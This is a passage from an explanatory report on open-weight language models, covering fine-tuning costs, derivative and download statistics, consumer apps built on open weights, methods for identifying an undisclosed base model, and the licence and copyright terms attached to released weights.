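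Checking the drafts costs far more. At a minute per draft, it takes 83 hours, or about $2,100 at the $25 an hour that Longpre and colleagues paid their data labellers.

The requests and answers come to about 2.5 million tokens, and the training program goes through them three times. With LoRA, training takes about four operations per weight for each token instead of six, because the program does not have to calculate changes to the original weights. The run takes 4 × 8 billion × 7.5 million operations, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷. A data-centre processor that performs 300 trillion useful operations a second would finish in 13 minutes. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the run costs less than $1, and a dozen attempts with different settings cost less than $10. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size takes around 7 million times as much computing.

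Before training, the pair set aside another 500 requests, 200 of which mention an allergy. They now give these to the original model, the fine-tuned one and a 4-bit copy. Suppose the fine-tuned model includes a forbidden ingredient in two of the 200 recipes and the 4-bit copy does so in five. The numbers are too small to prove that quantisation made the model worse, but either rate is unacceptable for someone with a nut allergy. The pair add an ordinary program that searches every recipe for the user's allergens before showing it, and use an 8-bit copy. If they had tested only the full-size model, they would not have known how the 4-bit copy behaved. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* also recommends testing quantised versions separately.

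They also have to decide where to run the model. If 10,000 people a day each ask for four recipes, the app produces 480 million tokens a month. Renting a processor around the clock at $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month, or $4.50 per million tokens. That is slightly more than the list price for output from GLM-5.2, a much larger model, although the host would also charge for input text. Hosts can charge less because they share each processor among many customers, while a processor rented for one dinner app would sit almost idle overnight. At first, the pair would probably be better off paying by the token, if they can find a host that accepts their adapter. With five times as many users, the rented processor would cost only 90 cents per million tokens, provided it could handle the load.

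Running the model on users' phones would remove that bill, but each user would have to download at least 4 gigabytes, and many phones could not run it. The pair could fine-tune a smaller model for phones, though they would have to repeat their tests.

On these assumptions, they spend about $2,200 before launch, excluding their own wages and the usual cost of building an app. Nearly all of it pays people to read recipes.

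### How many variants, and whose?

If the pair publish their adapter on Hugging Face, they can name Qwen3-8B in a field called base_model, which lists the adapter as a Qwen derivative. Most counts of derivatives rely on that field, so they miss adaptations that companies keep private, as the makers of a commercial app have good reason to do.

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They count a derivative if it names one of these as its base and has more than five downloads, excluding copies merely converted to GGUF or MLX. By their count, Mistral had 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Spam got through the filter in at least one month, June 2024, but it could hardly explain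 a two-year change.

These are shares of each month's new derivatives, so Qwen's share of all derivatives is smaller. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, which ranks second. It puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which works out to about 58,000 for Meta.

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that this is about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be including models published on its own hub, ModelScope, and may also be using a looser definition of a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 models derived from Qwen but more than 200,000 with some kind of Qwen tag.

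Many of the largest American releases are also derivatives. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the summer report, covers American open models with more than 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026. Most were adaptations of Chinese models. The headline compares this to copying homework, which is a little unfair because the total includes models that companies had only quantised, converted or tuned for particular chips. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model of that size. Nvidia did train its own model, with 561 billion parameters, as did the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Meta has since released the weights of Muse Spark Open, and Amazon has released those of Ergo.

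Credit for a download is equally uncertain. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads in the year to August 2025 of models created during that year, and attributed 16.4 per cent to lmstudio-community, 9.6 per cent to DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent to Qwen. But lmstudio-community republishes other companies' models for home computers, so tracing each copy back to its base model would move much of that share to those companies. Tracing can also mislead, because if a merged model has two parents, Longpre and colleagues credit only the first one listed.

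Most variants are rarely downloaded. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6 per cent of downloads to the top 200 models, but this appears to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues, whose research the report draws on, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

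凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. The total includes datasets and small applications as well as models.

### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face's public counter records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, and many of these requests are automatic. Software companies test their products every time they change the code, and each test may download a model again. The tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, download an old model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

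Longpre and colleagues used internal records that are stricter than the public count because they count each user at most once per model per day. They found 2.2 billion downloads across the site in just over five years. Using the public count, theCUBE Research reports about 1.55 billion in seven months for a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Even the strict method counts a daily test 365 times a year, so Longpre and colleagues limited most of their analysis to downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

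A large user may barely show up in download counts. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand of its own machines and serve ten million people without contacting Hugging Face again. A hosting company can do the same for all its customers. In its revised version, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) replaces "market share" with "usage share" and states that downloads do not directly measure deployments, requests or revenue.

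Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, according to theCUBE Research. That share includes models that aren't chatbots, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can search text by meaning. An app may use it for search and a much larger model for chat, so the download share isn't evidence that most people chat with tiny models. Lambert and Brand exclude models of this kind. In their data, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have a third of all downloads, and those under 10 billion have about three quarters.

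They also propose the Relative Adoption Metric to compare models of different sizes. It divides a model's downloads at a given age by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads after seven days, compared with about 24,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, so it scored nearly 7. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 19 after seven days and 20 after six months. The metric corrects for small models being cheaper to try, but automated tests can still inflate it.

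The number of tokens people send through a model is a closer measure of use than downloads. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly token figures from OpenRouter for its ten most used open models. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was left in the top ten. Yet Llama remained second only to Qwen in cumulative downloads. A model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi reached 27.2 per cent of tokens in January 2026, a month after its release, without a comparable number of downloads. These two cases show that downloads can be a very poor measure of how much a single company's models are used. Lambert and Brand say that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, which may be true of the broad shift from American to Chinese models.

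OpenRouter's figures are also incomplete because they leave out app makers that deal directly with a host or run models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a general measure because its users and selection of models are too limited.

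## Which consumer applications run on open weights, and how can anyone tell?

Download and token counts show which models developers use, but rarely which apps use those models. The best evidence of which model an app runs on is a statement from the app's maker. These statements go out of date quickly, because the maker can switch models overnight without changing anything the user sees.

### Apps whose makers have named the model

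Meta trains the model behind Meta AI, the assistant in its apps, but that doesn't show whether the assistant runs on open weights. It ran on Llama until April 2026. The closed Muse Spark then took over queries in the app and on the website, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that only selected partners could reach Muse Spark through an API, which made it more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before releasing it in October, so a downloaded copy may behave differently from the version in Meta's own products. Meta also said the closed Muse Wonder would soon power parts of its Muse assistant, starting with subscribers.

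DeepSeek's app is a clearer example. When it topped Apple's US download chart in January 2025, it ran on V3 and R1, two models whose weights anyone could download.

Some companies have used other firms' models in their search products. Perplexity, which answers questions from web pages, announced in February 2025 that it had built its Sonar model on Llama 3.3 70B, with further training to make the answers more accurate and readable. The same month, Tencent confirmed that it was testing DeepSeek R1, released only weeks earlier, with some users of the search function in WeChat, its messaging app. Tencent also trains its own models, which compete with DeepSeek's.

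Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. Proton listed the four open-weight models that Lumo used (Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small 3, OpenHands 32B and OLMo 2 32B) and said it ran them on its own servers in Europe. With a rented closed model, it would have had to send every question to the model's owner. DuckDuckGo, a search company that also advertises privacy, does send users' questions to other companies. Its Duck.ai service has offered closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Llama and Mistral Small, and it hides the user's internet address from the companies that run them. Those companies still receive the text of the question, which may identify the user.

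Airbnb uses open-weight models in customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. The service drew on thirteen models, including some from OpenAI and Google, so a guest could not tell which one had written a reply.

Prisma Labs said in 2022 that the "magic avatars" in its image app Lensa used Stable Diffusion. Users uploaded ten to twenty photos of themselves, and Prisma trained a separate copy of the model on each person's face. xAI's Grok chatbot is harder to classify. In August 2024 xAI said that Grok made pictures with FLUX.1, from the German company Black Forest Labs, which had published the weights of two versions and sold access to a stronger third. The name alone does not show which version Grok used.

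It is also hard to tell whether an AI feature on a phone uses an open model. Google's experimental AI Edge Gallery app lets people download Gemma and use it offline. Many Android phones also come with Gemini Nano, a closed model that shares its architecture with Gemma 3n. Two models can share an architecture, which sets the order of the calculation, and still have completely different weights. Users can at least check whether a feature runs on the phone by trying it in flight mode.

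Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, first trained its own models. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison, the company saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own", which would free resources for the later training that gives characters their personalities. Those third-party models could have been closed, but Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* summarises a later company post about turning open-source models into characters. Character.AI has also published training software that it first developed to explore fine-tuning DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek is therefore a plausible base for some of its characters, although the company may have experimented with the model without ever using it in the app.

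### What people do with open models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter has published the most detailed figures on how people use open-weight models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

The researchers could not read anyone's messages. OpenRouter itself classified about 0.25 per cent of prompts and answers, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. It sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google program that sorts text by subject. The program returned labels such as "Roleplaying Games", each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and OpenRouter discarded those below 0.5. The researchers then grouped the remaining labels into broad categories. They had consistent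 labels only from May 2025, so the results describe roughly the second half of that year.

Role-play made up about 52 per cent of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and programming 15 to 20 per cent. The role-play category includes games, interactive fiction and adult content as well as companions. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens were labelled as games, 15.6 per cent as writers' resources and 15.4 per cent as adult material. The mix also varied widely by model family. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of Qwen's.

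Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models because developers can customise them and their content filters are often weaker. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70 per cent of role-play tokens. By late October closed models had 42 per cent and Western open models had 43, which leaves about 15 for Chinese open models. (A caption in the study describes an even split between Chinese and other open models, which does not fit these numbers.) Filters may explain part of the change, but price probably matters too, since role-play uses so many tokens.

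A chat app usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, the first uses 300, the second 600, and the fiftieth 15,000. The total is 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 382,500 tokens, although the user and the model have written only 15,000. One person's fifty-exchange role-play therefore uses as many tokens as 765 people each asking one 500-token question. If role-play accounts for half of all tokens, far fewer than half of users may be role-playing.

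The labels are also rough. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, and the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so the program typically read about 4 per cent of the text. In a role-play app the opening usually describes the character, so the program could label a conversation as role-play even if the user later asked for help with homework. The study also excludes prompts that fit no category from most of its analyses, which would make every other category's share look larger.

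OpenRouter's data leaves out most consumers, including anyone who asks WeChat or Lumo a question, although Aubakirova and colleagues call it a representative view of how people use language models. The figures also predate every major release of 2026. Programming rose from about 11 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter to more than half over 2025, and the open-weight models released since then may well have a larger share of programming too.

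### Training characters for Instagram

Meta runs a role-play product for a much larger audience. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create and share AI characters, each with a name, traits and instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted Llama 3.1 for this purpose, producing 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. Meta owned Llama and could have done this work without publishing the model, but an outside company could use the same method on the downloaded weights.

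For each new version, Meta collected conversations with the previous one, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. No single character could account for more than 3 per cent of the sample, and at least 10 per cent had to be opening exchanges. Paid annotators then saw two possible replies to the same message and chose the more engaging one. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases.

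Meta used these choices to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The model estimates the probability that an annotator will prefer reply A to reply B as

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the choices annotators made. Meta left out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because the model might otherwise have learned to reward replies just for being long or cheerful.

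Smaller models predicted what users would do next, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes. Meta found most of these predictions too unreliable and used only two to help select training examples: whether the user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It then fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring replies and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

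Meta tested eight versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. Higher engagement does not mean the chats were good for users, which is a serious concern when some of them are teenagers.

With a rented closed model, Meta could have collected ratings and shown users the best of several replies. Some owners of closed models also sell limited fine-tuning. But Meta turned copies of Llama into scoring models and repeatedly retrained the chat model. To do that with a closed model, it would have needed the owner to permit each kind of training and keep the same model available for more than a year. Most of the work was in what Meta added, including the annotators, the filters and the tests on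 live users. A small companion app can download Llama, but it doesn't have access to millions of Instagram conversations.

### Building a coding model on Kimi

Cursor is a code editor in which an AI model can read a project, change its files and run commands. Its maker sold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) argued that Cursor needed its own model because it depended on its competitors and could not easily match their cheap subscriptions. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2, which it had made from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

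*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two stages of training. The first continued Kimi's original training to improve its knowledge of code. The second used reinforcement learning on realistic programming problems. In a common form of this method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program tests the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

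Cursor trained Composer in the same harness its customers use, which is the software that shows files to the model and carries out its commands. This let Composer learn habits that work with Cursor's tools. An app maker that rents a model can write instructions for it about the app's tools, but usually cannot train it with those tools at large scale.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor would then have used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower quantity, so the ratio is uncertain. Either way, Cursor's work was very different from fine-tuning a model for the dinner app.

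Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Cursor created that test, partly from its own code, so it may favour a model trained for Cursor. Cursor made the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same base by the same method. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, ranked it third among coding agents. Composer 2.5 costs $2.50 per million output tokens in standard mode, a tenth of what Claude Opus 4.6 cost in March.

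Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a host that also provides reinforcement learning. Cursor needed to be able to change the weights, but it could pay someone else to store and run them. It still had to supply the programming problems, the harness and the tests.

Cursor soon had the means to do without another company's base model. In June, 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), a Chinese news account, reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion and that Cursor had announced a new model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on over 100,000 processors.

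### Finding a base model that the app maker has not named

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. eWeek reported that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. One reference was a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the data that Cursor's software exchanged with its server. The "rl" presumably stood for reinforcement learning.

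A name like that is strong evidence, since a company has little reason to give its own model a competitor's name, though it may be left over from an earlier version. When a model runs on a phone or laptop, the app has to store the weights there, and an investigator may be able to open the file. A GGUF file records the architecture and often the model's name. A developer can delete the name, but the program needs the number and size of the layers to run the model. Those dimensions narrow the list of possible models but don't prove which one it is, because companies copy each other's designs. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek V3 and then trained its own weights.

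**Token vocabularies.** Each family of models has its own vocabulary, or list of tokens, so the same odd string of letters may be five tokens in one family and seven in another. Many paid services report how many tokens they charge for. An investigator can send thirty odd strings and compare the counts with those from each published vocabulary. If an unrelated vocabulary had a one-in-three chance of matching each count, it would match all thirty about once in 200 trillion tries. The test reliably identifies a vocabulary, but several models may share it. Qwen models of many sizes share a vocabulary, and a company can also adopt an existing one for a model trained from scratch. Ordinary chat apps do not show token counts, so most users cannot run this test.

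Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is unreliable, because the app maker can tell it to give any name and the model may have learned the wrong one from its training data. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 often told users that it was ChatGPT, most likely because its training data included text that ChatGPT had written. An unusual ability that two models share is better evidence that one is based on the other. In 2024, a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret pictures. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest noticed that it could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, as their own MiniCPM model could. They had labelled the training images themselves and had not published them, and the two models made similar mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

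**Statistical tests on answers.** In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a program to recognise a model from its replies to a few carefully chosen questions. With eight questions, the program identified 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy. However, an app maker's fine-tuning could change the replies, and such a program may match a model missing from its training data to the most similar one included there.

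A different test checks whether a host is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to hosted versions of Llama and to reference copies, and measured how much the two sets of answers differed. They then pooled the answers and split them at random many times. If a random split almost never produced so large a difference, the hosted model was probably not the same as the reference. Of 31 hosted versions, 11 failed. A heavily compressed copy of the right model can also fail, so a failure does not prove that the host used another company's model. Fine-tuning changes the answers too, so the test cannot rule out that an app's model descends from Llama.

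**Comparing the weights** gives the strongest evidence, but it requires access to both models' weights. If two companies separately trained matrices the size of the one in the LoRA example, with 16,777,216 weights, the correlation between them should usually be within a few multiples of 1/√16,777,216, or about 0.0002, of zero. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have a correlation close to 1 with the original. If the copy was made with a rank-16 adapter, the difference between the two matrices would have rank 16 or less, apart from rounding errors. Someone can try to hide the copying by reordering rows and columns throughout the model in a way that doesn't change its answers, but an investigator can often work out the new order and reverse it.

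Cruder comparisons can produce false alarms. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro model on Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights were spread in each layer, rather than matching individual weights, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself. Separately trained models of similar design can have similar patterns, so a correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high.

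For most consumer apps, an investigator can see only the answers, and can use each one to identify only the model that produced it. Airbnb's service uses thirteen models, and a few test questions might all reach the same one.

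## What conditions come with the weights, and are they kept?

Most app makers that hide the name of their model aren't breaking any rule. A sponsor publishes weights with a licence, which sets out what others may do with the files and on what conditions. The most common licences don't require an app to name its model, and the licences that require it include exceptions.

### Permissive licences

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material, as long as every copy includes the original copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who shares an altered copy to mark the files they changed. It also gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, but they lose it if they sue anyone over a claim that the work infringes a patent.

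Lambert lists DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo under the MIT licence, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both licences were written before anyone published large models. In 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, issued OpenMDW, an alternative that covers weights, data and code together.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences impose duties only when someone passes on a copy. An app maker that runs DeepSeek on its own servers sends users answers, not weights, so it doesn't have to give them a licence notice. If the makers of the dinner app stored Qwen3-8B on users' phones, they would have to include the licence, which apps usually put on a settings page.

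Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms, which prohibited certain uses and required anyone who shared a derivative to pass those prohibitions on. Lambert notes that the terms also let Google restrict use remotely. Google could not have switched off a copy on someone's laptop, but a cautious company might not want to build on a model that Google had reserved the right to restrict. Google removed that worry by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

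### The conditions that sponsors add

Custom licences usually add a limit on size or revenue, a duty to display the model's name, or a list of banned uses. These are the main terms for five models:

| Model | Who needs the sponsor's approval | Name the product must show | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | "Built with Llama" | A long list, including military use |
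| Muse Spark Open | Hosts with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Military use and critical infrastructure |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that host models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | "Kimi K3", above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Only what the law forbids |
| MiniMax M3 | Makers of products earning more than $20 million a year | "Built with MiniMax M3", for any commercial use | Military use, hate speech, harm to minors and others |
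| GLM-5.3 | Companies that host models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months | None | None added |

If a company had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before Meta released a Llama model, it must ask Meta for a licence to use that model, and Meta can refuse for any reason. A company that passes 700 million later can keep using that version.

The newer limits mostly apply to companies that host the models. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. Moonshot AI makes a similar distinction for Kimi K3. A company needs an agreement if it sells access that gives customers "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", but not if it only builds the model into features of an app. The $20 million threshold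 counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates. A cloud company that earns $25 million a year must therefore negotiate an agreement even if it expects only $50,000 of that from Kimi.

The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, summarising an August 2026 Reuters report, wrote that Moonshot was asking some of these companies for up to 30 per cent of revenue. Alibaba was preparing similar terms for Qwen3.8 Max. A host that gives up 30 per cent of its revenue must raise its price by about 43 per cent to keep the same amount per token (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

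Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, requires a security review instead of an agreement. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu decides what the review covers and how it is done. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company had delayed the weights over cybersecurity risk, so the review may be a genuine safety measure. But it applies only to very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so a small host that knows nothing about its customers doesn't need one.

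**Branding.** Meta lets companies put the required Llama label on a website, on an about page or in the documentation, where few users will see it. Moonshot requires companies to display its model's name prominently in the product itself. Meta also requires anyone who releases a model made from Llama to begin that model's name with "Llama".

Lists of banned uses mostly cover conduct that is already illegal or plainly harmful, but some terms affect ordinary products. Meta's policy for Llama, for example, requires app makers to tell users about known dangers of their system. Companies releasing models have also banned training competing ones. An earlier licence from the Chinese company MiniMax forbade using a model's output to improve any other large language model.

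Companies often change their terms between versions. Willison (2026) recalled that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the display requirement to the MIT licence. Moonshot added the revenue limit for hosts with K3. MiniMax, by contrast, has loosened its terms. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* records that every commercial user of its earlier M2.7 model needed permission in advance.

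Like Meta, Zhipu attached conditions to a large model, GLM-5.3, and released a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence (MIT). Licences for image generators follow a similar pattern. Black Forest Labs released the fastest version of FLUX.1 under Apache 2.0 and a better one for non-commercial use only. Since 2024 Stability AI has required companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to pay for a licence to its newer Stable Diffusion models.

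### Three companies choose a model

Suppose three companies are choosing between Gemma 4, Llama 4, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 for a chat product, and each plans to run the model on machines it controls.

The first is a two-person companion app that earns $4,000 a month. With Gemma 4 or Kimi K3, its makers don't have to display a label or ask permission, though they would probably need a host to run K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes. With MiniMax M3, they must display the label and notify the company once by email. With Llama 4, they must display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy. If they live in the European Union, they can't use Llama 4, because Meta doesn't license its multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, to people or companies there. EU residents may still use an app that someone elsewhere has built on Llama 4.

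The second company is a start-up with 12 million users and $30 million in monthly revenue. Gemma 4 is still free of conditions, and Llama 4 still requires only the label and compliance with the policy. Kimi K3 requires the start-up to show the name "Kimi K3" in the app, because its monthly revenue is above $20 million. The start-up needs no agreement as long as it sells only an app. If it also sold other developers access to its model, it would have to negotiate before using K3 for any commercial purpose. An app that lets users write a character's full instructions and choose its settings is harder to classify as one or the other, because those users arguably have meaningful control over the inputs. MiniMax M3 requires the start-up to get written permission, because its revenue is eighteen times the yearly limit.

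The third company, a social network with a billion users, can use Gemma 4 on the same terms as the two-person app. To use Llama 4, it needs permission from Meta, a direct competitor, assuming it already had more than 700 million users in March 2025. It also needs written permission from MiniMax to use MiniMax's model. Kimi K3 requires the display, and if the network owns even a small business that sells access to models, it must also negotiate an agreement with Moonshot before putting K3 in its chat app.

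Anyone who uses K3 through one of Moonshot's certified hosts is exempt from both the agreement and the requirement to display the name. The start-up could therefore drop the name from its app by renting K3 from one of those hosts.

### What happens in practice

Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows that a branding requirement can have little effect. Moonshot's licence for the model required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display its name. Cursor's maker had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, yet it launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. One of Cursor's founders later called the omission a mistake. Moonshot, which evidently did not want to treat a paying customer as a violator, congratulated the company and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

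Developers haven't consistently followed Meta's rule that the names of models built on Llama must start with "Llama", either. DeepSeek put its own name first in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Meta is not known to have objected. Nvidia did follow the rule, with names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Lambert says branding duties "largely have never stuck".

Banned uses are even harder to police. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers. The same month, Meta made an exception to its ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

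Researchers have also traced licences on a larger scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed the family trees of models on Hugging Face and found that derivatives tended to move from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones, often against the original's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models from Hugging Face into projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In 35.5 per cent of the model-to-project cases it traced, the project dropped restrictive terms by using a permissive licence.

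Not all of these cases are violations. A programmer may release their own code under the MIT licence even if that code downloads Llama when it first runs, because the licence then covers only the code. But an app maker who reads "MIT" on the project's front page could easily miss Meta's conditions.

People often fail to meet even the simplest duty, which is to keep the full licence text with each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a later audit by the same research group, found that about 96 per cent of the permissively labelled models it examined lacked this text. Most of this is probably carelessness, since the hub lets an uploader choose a licence from a menu without attaching the document.

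### Does copyright protect weights?

Sponsors write their licences as though they own copyright in the weights, but they may not own it. Copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, however much work had gone into it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. Engineers write the training code and choose the data, but the training process sets the value of each weight, so the weights may not count as human expression.

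A sponsor could reply that a photographer doesn't place each dot in a picture either, but still owns the copyright because they chose the light, angle and timing. That argument is reasonable, though an engineer can't foresee the weights the way a photographer can roughly foresee the picture. A sponsor could also point out that copyright protects compiled programs even though a computer produces the final file. That comparison is weaker because a compiled program is a translation of text that a person wrote.

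European law also protects some databases because of the money spent on them. But in a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's highest court held that money spent creating data, rather than collecting existing data, does not count, so weights would probably not qualify.

If copyright does apply to the weights, everyone who copies them needs permission, wherever they found them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. Without copyright, the company that released the weights has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept Llama's terms before they download it from the official page, but someone who gets a copy from another account may not have agreed to any terms.

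In March 2023, after the first LLaMA weights leaked, Meta asserted copyright in a takedown notice to GitHub over a tool that downloaded them. GitHub removed the tool, so no judge considered whether Meta owned the weights. Lambert noted in October 2026 that much of these licences remained untested in court. Judges in London and Munich did rule on AI models in November 2025, but the question was whether the models contained copies of other people's photographs and song lyrics.

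Large companies may comply anyway, because they are easy to find, have a lot to lose and would rather pay than become the test case. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, according to Exploring ChatGPT.

Such agreements carry a separate sanctions risk. The technology blog Interconnected points out that if the US government sanctioned Moonshot, a contract to host Kimi would clearly count as doing business with the company. A host that had only downloaded the weights under the MIT license would have no such contract.

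### Keeping rivals out, or charging for a gift?

Llama's user limit looks like an attempt to keep rivals out, though for companies that host the model, at least, the licence seems to have been a way for Meta to get paid. The limit names no price, and because Meta counts users only at release, it applies to companies that are already huge but not to those that grow later. When Meta introduced it in 2023, very few companies had 700 million monthly users, and several of them, including Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance, competed with Meta. Yet Meta also let Google, Amazon and Microsoft host Llama, and according to a court filing made public in 2025, it took a share of revenue from companies that did so.

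The terms for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are easier to defend as a charge for using the models. A host that sells access to Kimi competes with Moonshot's own paid service without having paid for the training. Asking the host for part of its revenue seems fair, and it affects small app makers only through somewhat higher prices. But neither company publishes a rate. Moonshot could ask one host for 10 per cent and another for 30, or turn down a host it regards as a threat.

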